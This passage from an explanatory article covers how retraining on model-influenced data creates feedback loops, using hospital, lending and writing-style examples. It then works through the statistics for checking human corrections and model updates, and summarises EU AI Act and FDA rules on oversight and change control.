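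- **The kind of model.** With a 20% rate of false alarms, a simple model declined far less than a neural network with four hidden layers, which could fit the false labels more closely. Standard methods for preventing overfitting also reduced the decline.
- **Human correction.** When the simulation corrected half of the false alarms at random, the model declined less than one whose threshold had been set to produce half as many.

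The last result suggests that random label corrections can remove some false alarms that the model is confident about, while raising the threshold removes only borderline ones.

The false labels are hard to find afterwards. On a credit-risk dataset, none of three automated methods found them more often than chance. On the hospital data, the best remedy was to leave every flagged patient out of the retraining, which also discards many correct labels. Adam and colleagues also cite an analysis by Malik of Zestimate, Zillow's house-price model. Malik found that the model amplified errors in house prices, particularly by inflating prices after it had overestimated them.

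A model's successes can also corrupt its training data. CHARTwatch, which St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto introduced in October 2020, warns staff when a patient on a medical ward is likely to deteriorate. If staff respond to a warning and the patient recovers, the record looks like a false alarm. A model retrained on enough such records would learn to stop warning about patients like those it had helped to save.

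Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, estimated how serious this problem was for CHARTwatch. They surveyed clinicians and reviewed patients' charts for 100 consecutive alerts, then simulated retraining under different assumptions about how often an alert saves a patient. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random patient who deteriorates above one who doesn't. In the simulation closest to what they had observed, where one alert in ten saves a patient, each retraining reduced AUC by less than two percentage points, but the losses added up.

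Leaving patients who had an alert and did not deteriorate out of the training data may reduce the damage, according to Colacci and colleagues. But some of those alerts were false alarms. Without them, every remaining alert in the data was followed by deterioration, so the model may learn to raise the alarm too readily.

A larger simulation, based on data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions, found bigger losses (ACP Internist, *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time*, 2023). After one retraining, a model that predicts deaths lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity, which is the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged. Models can also corrupt each other's data. When hospitals in the simulation introduced a model for kidney injury and one for deaths at the same time, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. A model that is never retrained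 could therefore still become less accurate because of another tool on the same ward.

### One model for everyone, or one each

When many people use the same model, a feedback loop can also make them more alike. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) studies this for writing style, using a mathematical model in which each writer has a preferred style but moves partway towards the language model's. The paper compares a shared model that never changes, a shared model retrained on everyone's writing, and personal models that each learn partly from their own user.

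Suppose two writers prefer styles that are 10 units apart, and each settles halfway between their own preference and the style of a shared model. If the model is fixed, they end up 5 units apart. Retraining the model on their writing changes the style they both move towards, but they still end up 5 units apart. So when everyone conforms equally, sharing a model reduces variety, but retraining it does not reduce variety further.

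Personal models preserve more of the difference. If c is how far writers conform (0.5 here) and r is the share of each model's new training data that comes from its own user, the final distance is

10 × (1 − c) / (1 − rc)

When r is two-thirds, the writers end up 7.5 units apart, and when r is 1, they stay 10 units apart. In simulations with 100 writers, a measure of variety tripled as r rose from 0 to 1. These results rest on theory and simulated data, and nobody has yet checked them against real writing.

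In lending, personal models would also preserve loan officers' own mistakes and prejudices. A shared model would make their decisions more consistent, but this helps applicants only if the decisions are also right.

### How much independent data a loop needs

New data that the model hasn't influenced can keep a feedback loop under control. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) studies models that learn partly from their own labels. One example is a hypothetical set of photographs of female health workers, two-thirds of them nurses and one-third doctors, with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. A model that always gives the likeliest answer will label every new photograph "nurse", and retraining on those labels makes the imbalance worse. A model that randomly labels two-thirds of them "nurse" and the rest "doctor" will mislabel more individuals but keep the overall proportions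 right.

In each round of their procedure, people label m new examples and the current model labels k. If training never adds more than a bias of δ to what is already in the data, then however many rounds follow, the total bias stays below

δ × (m + k) / m

Suppose each retraining of the lender's model adds at most one percentage point of bias. The total bias cannot exceed two points if half of the new labels are independent of the model, five points if a fifth are, and 20 points if a twentieth are.

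The experiments mostly fitted this pattern. In a set of images where half showed dogs, the share that the model labelled "dog" rose by only 0.8 points over 90 rounds, even when the model supplied 80% of the new labels. Accuracy also improved because the dataset was growing. The result was much worse for photographs of activities such as cooking, where 70% of the people were women. The first model already labelled 90% of the people as women, a bias of 20 points. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when the model supplied 80% of the new labels. It was still 95% when the model supplied half, because independent data can't keep the bias low if each round of training adds a large bias of its own.

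Taori and Hashimoto assume that the model has no influence on the people who label the other examples. Officers who see the model's recommendation before deciding don't meet that condition, so the lender can't treat their decisions as independent of the model. Developers may also need a way to recognise their own model's output. Taori and Hashimoto mention that Google began watermarking its machine translations because it worried about training on them later.

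Old data can help or hinder, depending on where it came from. In simulations by Adam and colleagues, frequent retraining did little extra harm if developers kept all the original records from before the model, but much more if they used only recent records. But Hardt shows that keeping everything can slow a model's recovery from an error. Suppose a language model has learned a wrong pattern, and each new batch of training data is 20% real text and 80% text the model generated. If developers train only on the latest batch, the error roughly halves every three rounds. If they keep all earlier data, the error still shrinks, but in the long run each halving takes about 32 times as many rounds as the one before.

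The lender therefore has a reason to keep the decisions officers made before the tool arrived, as long as they still reflect current applicants and policy. For each later decision, it should also record whether the officer saw a recommendation and what it was, so that it can give influenced labels less weight or leave them out.

Adam and colleagues suggest recording clinicians' opinions before and after they see a prediction, but only for a random sample of patients, to limit disruption. The difference between the two opinions measures how far the prediction moved the clinician in that case. This comparison misses the slower drift that Glickman and Sharot found, so the lender should also have some of the sampled applications judged by officers who have never used the tool.

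## Checking and running a correction process

A lender can't judge its correction process by its override rate, because overrides can fall as fast when the model is getting worse as when it is improving. Before an update reaches applicants, the lender needs evidence from cases the tool hasn't influenced. The table lists the steps in order and assumes that a reviewer needs 15 minutes to judge an application.

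| Step | Main cost | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Decide whether the correction should affect one case, one user or everyone | Time from someone with authority over the shared model | Preferences and one-off facts that would otherwise become general rules | Rules that turn out too broad in ways nobody foresaw |
| 2. Log the original output, the correction, its author and the reason | A minute or so per correction | Repeated faults, unusual users, corrections that need withdrawing | Errors that nobody corrected |
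| 3. Have people judge a random sample without seeing the output | 100 hours for 400 applications | Wrong outputs that officers accepted | Mistakes that the reviewers share with the tool |
| 4. Combine corrections that conflict | Several judgements of the same case | One person's slips and quirks | Mistakes that most people make |
| 5. Test the update on a held-out test set, overall and by subgroup | Collecting cases with known answers, and replacing them when they wear out | Updates that make the model worse | Problems that arise only when people use the model |
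| 6. Release the update in stages and keep the old version | Running two versions at once, and slower improvement | Faults in live use, before they reach everyone | Harm that takes years to appear, such as defaults |
| 7. Tell users what became of their corrections | Someone to write the replies | False beliefs about what a correction did | Whether the correction was right |

### Scope and record

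When an officer fixes a mistyped income, the correction applies only to that application. An officer's preference for debt ratios based on take-home pay can go into that officer's own settings if the lender's policy allows it. Counting delayed salaries as hardship changes a definition, so it should apply to everyone or no one. Otherwise a borrower's place in the queue would depend on who opened the email.

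The US Food and Drug Administration's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that makers of medical AI state in advance whether each planned change will be the same on all devices or differ between hospitals or patients, and which local conditions would justify a local version. Local versions take a lot of work to check. If each of 20 branches had its own model, testing every model on 400 cases would take 8,000 cases. When in doubt, the lender should choose the narrowest scope, because widening a rule later is easier than finding every decision that a rule wrongly affected.

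The log needs the same details for each correction as for an override, including the original output. It should also show the correction's status, such as waiting, rejected by a reviewer, or used to train version 12 of the model. Without a record of which corrections were used in training, the lender can't remove a bad one from the next round. The FDA asks manufacturers how they would stop someone from maliciously adding or deleting training data, and a log helps because 300 corrections from one account in an afternoon would stand out. The reason for a correction is usually the least reliable field, since a busy officer may pick the first option on the menu, so a few reasons are worth checking against the files.

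### Judging a random sample blind

Corrections come only from cases where somebody noticed a problem. To find the problems nobody noticed, the lender draws applications at random, including ones nobody corrected, and asks other people to judge them without seeing the tool's score or the officer's decision. An outside auditor should draw the sample from the lender's full list of applications. If the vendor supplies the sample, the auditor can't tell what the vendor left out.

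For the email classifier, the lender can use careful blind judgements to measure accuracy directly. Lending is harder. If the reviewers are right in a share r of cases, the tool is right in a share a, and their errors are unrelated, they will agree in a share

m = ar + (1 − a)(1 − r)

If a tool is right 90% of the time, reviewers are right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, they agree in 74% of cases (m = 0.74). A lender that treated the reviewers' answers as correct would conclude that its tool was 74% accurate. If the lender knew the reviewers' accuracy, r, it could calculate the tool's true accuracy as a = (m + r − 1)/(2r − 1), but this formula fails when the errors are related. For example, if the reviewers made all ten of the tool's mistakes per 100 cases and ten more of their own, they would agree with it in 90 cases. The FDA asks manufacturers whether errors in their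 reference answers are independent of the device's errors or tend to coincide with them.

So in lending, repayments are a better measure of accuracy than blind judgements. Blind judgements are still useful for finding mistyped inputs, measuring how much the tool sways officers, and supplying training data that the current recommendation hasn't influenced.

### Majority vote, weighted vote or expert

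Suppose three officers label the same emails as "hardship" or "other", and their errors are unrelated. A majority vote treats them as equals. A weighted vote gives an officer who is right with probability p a weight of

log(p / (1 − p))

and picks the label with the larger total.

| The three officers' accuracy | Best officer alone | Majority vote | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 80%, 80% | 80% | 89.6% | 89.6% |
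| 90%, 80%, 70% | 90% | 90.2% | 90.2% |
| 90%, 60%, 60% | 90% | 79.2% | 90% |

Majority voting works well among people of similar skill, and it needs no record of who has been right before. It does badly in the last row, where two weak officers can outvote a strong one. The weighted vote avoids this because the weak officers' weights of 0.41 each add up to less than the strong officer's 2.20. In the middle row, the weights make no difference because the two less accurate officers together narrowly outweigh the best one.

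The third option is to send disagreements to an expert. Three officers who are each right 80% of the time will disagree on 48 of 100 emails. If the expert is right about 95% of those, overall accuracy rises to 96.8%, but the expert has to read nearly half the emails. The expert also never sees the emails on which all three officers made the same mistake. That happens on fewer than one email per 100 in this example, but it would happen much more often if the officers shared a prejudice or had all seen the same wrong suggestion from the tool, so the lender should send the expert a few unanimous cases too.

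An expert can settle what a policy means or whether a payslip is genuine. It would be a mistake to use an expert the same way for loan outcomes, because even senior people can't know who will repay.

### Estimating who is reliable

Weighting requires an estimate of each person's accuracy, and early estimates are poor. An officer who was right in 18 of 20 checked cases could plausibly have a long-run accuracy anywhere from about 70% to 97%. One remedy is to pull each estimate towards the average, for instance by adding 20 imaginary cases, 16 of them correct, to match the officers' average of 80%. The officer's estimate then falls from 90% to (18 + 16)/(20 + 20), or 85%. The estimate for a newcomer who got two out of two right is 82% instead of 100%.

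The lender should estimate a loan officer's accuracy separately for applicants who repay and those who default. If 70% of applicants would repay, an officer who approved everyone would be right 70% of the time but contribute no information.

When the answers haven't arrived, agreement between officers can stand in for them. If officers 1 and 2 are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, regardless of the true answer, and their errors are unrelated, their rate of agreement a₁₂ satisfies

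2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

Three officers give three such equations, which together yield

(2p₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)

Suppose officers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of cases, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Then (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. If officer 1 does better than chance, 2p₁ − 1 is 0.8, so officer 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation, which doesn't require knowing the right answer to any case, gives 80% for officer 2 and 70% for officer 3.

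The method fails when officers make the same errors. Three officers who always copied the tool would agree every time, and the formula would rate each of them as perfect. The method is safe to use only on the blind sample, and even there, officers who all distrusted seasonal workers would be rated as more accurate than they are.

The lender can check more directly by slipping old applications with known outcomes into officers' queues. It gets results the same day, but the old cases include only people it once approved.

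When outcomes arrive gradually, early results can mislead because failures are recorded before successes. Suppose 20 of 100 two-year loans will default, half of them in the first year. After a year, the records will show ten defaults and no completed repayments, so an officer scored only on settled loans would appear to have approved nothing but defaulters. The lender should compare loans of the same age on a measure such as the share three months behind on payments after one year, and later check how well that measure predicted the final results.

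### Applicants whose outcomes nobody sees

Waiting doesn't show a lender whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Suppose the tool approves 700 of 1,000 applicants, and 650 of those approved repay. If all 300 rejected applicants would have repaid, the tool was right in only 65% of cases. If none of them would have, it was right in 95%. Keeping more careful repayment records can't narrow that range.

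The lender can narrow it by approving some rejected applicants at random. Suppose 50 of the 300 would have repaid, which makes the tool 90% accurate, and the lender approves 30 of the 300. On average, five will repay and 25 will default. At the earlier figures of 1,000 gained per repaid loan and 4,000 lost per default, the experiment costs 95,000. Five repayments out of 30 is also weak evidence, since it is compatible with anywhere from about 17 to 104 of the 300 having been wrongly rejected. The 25 who default also have debts they would otherwise have avoided.

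Smaller loans would reduce the cost, but people may find them easier to repay than full-sized loans. The lender could also concentrate on applicants just below the threshold, who are more likely to repay and whose cases officers argue about most. If it approves one in five of these applicants and one in 50 of the rest, each result must count for five people in the first group and 50 in the second. Otherwise the estimate would mainly reflect the borderline cases.

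The lender can also estimate how often borderline applicants repay, at no extra cost, by comparing its officers' decisions. Suppose it assigns applications at random, and a strict officer approves 60% of applicants, of whom 5% default, while a lenient one approves 70%, of whom 8% default. Per 100 applicants, that is 3 defaults for the strict officer and 5.6 for the lenient one. The lenient officer's ten extra approvals therefore brought 2.6 extra defaults, so about 74% of those borderline applicants repaid, less than the 80% the lender needs to break even. This estimate assumes that the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict one would, and it doesn't cover applicants whom both officers reject.

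### How many cases to check

Even a perfectly random sample gives a slightly wrong figure by chance. The typical size of that error, called the standard error, is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

for a model that is right with probability p and a sample of n independently checked cases. With p at 0.9 and n at 400, it is √(0.09/400) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points. Measured accuracy will fall within about two standard errors of the truth 95% of the time, so a model that is still 90% accurate could score anywhere from 87% to 93%.

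If true accuracy has fallen three points to 87%, a check of 400 cases will show a statistically significant fall only about half the time. Checking 1,600 cases halves the standard error to 0.75 points and raises the chance of detecting the fall to about 97%, but takes 400 hours of reviewing instead of 100.

That calculation assumes the lender knows accuracy used to be exactly 90%. If it measured the old figure on a different 400 cases, the standard error of the difference is 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points, and a three-point fall could easily be chance.

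Running both versions on the same 400 cases is more precise, because the cases that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference between them. Suppose the new version corrects eight of the old one's mistakes and makes 20 new ones. It then gets 12 fewer cases right, a loss of three percentage points. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven among the 28 cases where they differ would occur about 4% of the time.

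The lender should measure accuracy separately for important subgroups. If seasonal workers make up a tenth of applicants, a random sample of 400 includes about 40 of them, and the standard error of the accuracy estimate for that group is 4.7 percentage points. To make that estimate more precise, the lender can sample more seasonal workers, then reduce their weight when it calculates overall accuracy. It should also choose the subgroups beforehand, because with ten independent subgroups and the usual 5% significance threshold, there is a 40% chance that at least one will show a "significant" change when nothing has changed.

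### Passing or failing an update

Before anyone sees an update's results, the lender should write down what the update must achieve. The FDA gives the example of a hospital monitor whose maker retrains it to reduce false alarms. To pass, the new version must raise significantly fewer false alarms, and its ability to detect deteriorating patients must stay within a fixed margin of the original's.

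The margin matters because a worse version can easily pass a test of "no significant fall" when there are too few cases. Suppose the lender's new version makes 15 new mistakes and corrects 13 old ones in 400 cases. Its score is half a percentage point lower, which is far from statistically significant, but the true fall could plausibly be as much as three points. If the lender tolerates a fall of at most two points, the update fails unless more cases rule out a larger fall.

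Each version should be compared with both the original and its predecessor, as the FDA recommends. A half-point drop in accuracy from one update is too small to detect in a sample of 400, but six such drops add up to three points. For the lender, the test should report false rejections and false approvals separately for each group, because selective correction can raise accuracy in every group while widening the gap between their approval rates.

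When an update fails, the FDA expects the manufacturer to record the failure and not release the change. The manufacturer may test again if it finds that something other than the update caused the failure. Trying small variations until one passes would make the test set less reliable, for the same reason that editing words to suit 100 film reviews did. The FDA asks manufacturers who reuse test data how they will keep developers from learning too much about it.

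### Releasing it, and taking it back

A silent trial of the new version reveals crashes and sudden jumps in the approval rate, but not how officers will respond to its recommendations. To learn that, the lender could use the new version on a random 5% of applications, then 25%, then all of them.

With 1,000 applications a week, a version that is three percentage points less accurate makes 30 extra wrong recommendations a week at full release and 1.5 at the 5% stage. But the 5% stage takes eight weeks to produce 400 cases, and most defaults will take far longer to appear. Staged release therefore protects applicants more against obvious faults than against a slow loss of accuracy.

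To restore an earlier version, the lender needs the saved model along with the threshold, stored instructions and input-preparation program that were used with it. Even OpenAI needed about a day to restore the earlier GPT-4o. Restoring the old version doesn't undo decisions the bad one has already influenced, so the lender also needs a log of which version each officer saw. It can then review the applications behind those decisions and keep the decisions out of the next training set.

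### Telling users what happened

The lender should tell the officer specifically what it did with a correction, for example, "We corrected this applicant's income. The model has not changed." If the lender turned the correction down, it should give the reason, which may prompt the officer to supply better evidence. If it used the correction in training, it should name the model version and report how that version performed, without implying that this one correction caused any improvement.

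The FDA recommends telling users about differences in performance and known problems that an update addressed. It also advises manufacturers not to mention a change in a device's labelling until the available version includes it, because doing so would mislead users. By that standard, the makers of a lending tool shouldn't say it learns from corrections that are still in a queue.

Applicants may also need to know about a correction. The FDA asks whether manufacturers will rerun old patient data through an updated model, and whether they will tell patients if the results differ in a way that matters. After fixing a fault, a lender could rescore recently rejected applicants and invite those affected to apply again.

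### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act treats most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. *Article 14*, as the European Commission publishes it, requires providers, the companies that supply such systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

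- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely

The article guarantees that people can override the system but sets no standard for how often their overrides must be right. It comes closest to requiring independent judgements for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Exceptions are possible for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

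*Article 15*, also published by the European Commission, covers what happens after the correction. Providers must declare their systems' accuracy in the instructions, and the systems must perform consistently throughout their lives. If a system continues to learn after release, its provider must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must deal with any feedback loops that remain. The rule on continued learning clearly applies to a tool that learns from officers' decisions as they make them, but less clearly to a model that a vendor retrains once a year and releases as a new version.

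These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them.

| Systems | When the high-risk rules apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products listed in Annex I, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use on the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly from then on |
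| High-risk systems intended for public authorities, even if already in use | Providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 |

A private lender that has its tool running before December 2027 may therefore stay outside these rules for years, until it significantly changes the design. The same regulation already helps with subgroup tests. It lets deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems, process sensitive data such as ethnic origin where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, provided they follow the Act's safeguards. Previously, only providers had this permission.

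Companies have little official detail on how to comply. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards and published only one of them, on quality management.

### US rules for medical AI

In the United States, the maker of a medical device generally needs fresh authorisation for a significant change. This requirement is less suitable for a model that is retrained every few months than for a device like a pacemaker. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that a 2022 law lets manufacturers submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again.

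The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. These recommendations aren't binding, but the law does set binding limits. For example, the device must keep its intended use, and a significant change outside the plan will probably need a new application. A hospital tool could therefore be allowed to retrain on new scans of the same kind, but not to start diagnosing a different disease.

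Few manufacturers use such plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Dabek and colleagues found them for only 43 of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. About three-quarters of the plans specified how the manufacturer would notify users. Of those, 70% relied on changes to the labelling or instructions, and only 33% used a notice in the device's interface, where a doctor would be more likely to see it.

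Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has been through the process. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update that Fibresolve's developers made under an authorised plan. The plan required the new version to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it detects) and specificity. The developers used a locked test set and ensured that no patient appeared in both the training and test data. Before deployment, they also had to check that the new version was not unacceptably worse than the old one in any subgroup they examined.

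Fibresolve shows that a company can apply the testing steps to a product already on the market. Zalando's random blocking of managers' discounts shows that a company can also measure the value of human changes. Neither case tested the whole process from a user's correction to a better model, so a lender that followed all seven steps would have to measure for itself whether the gain was worth the reviewers' time.
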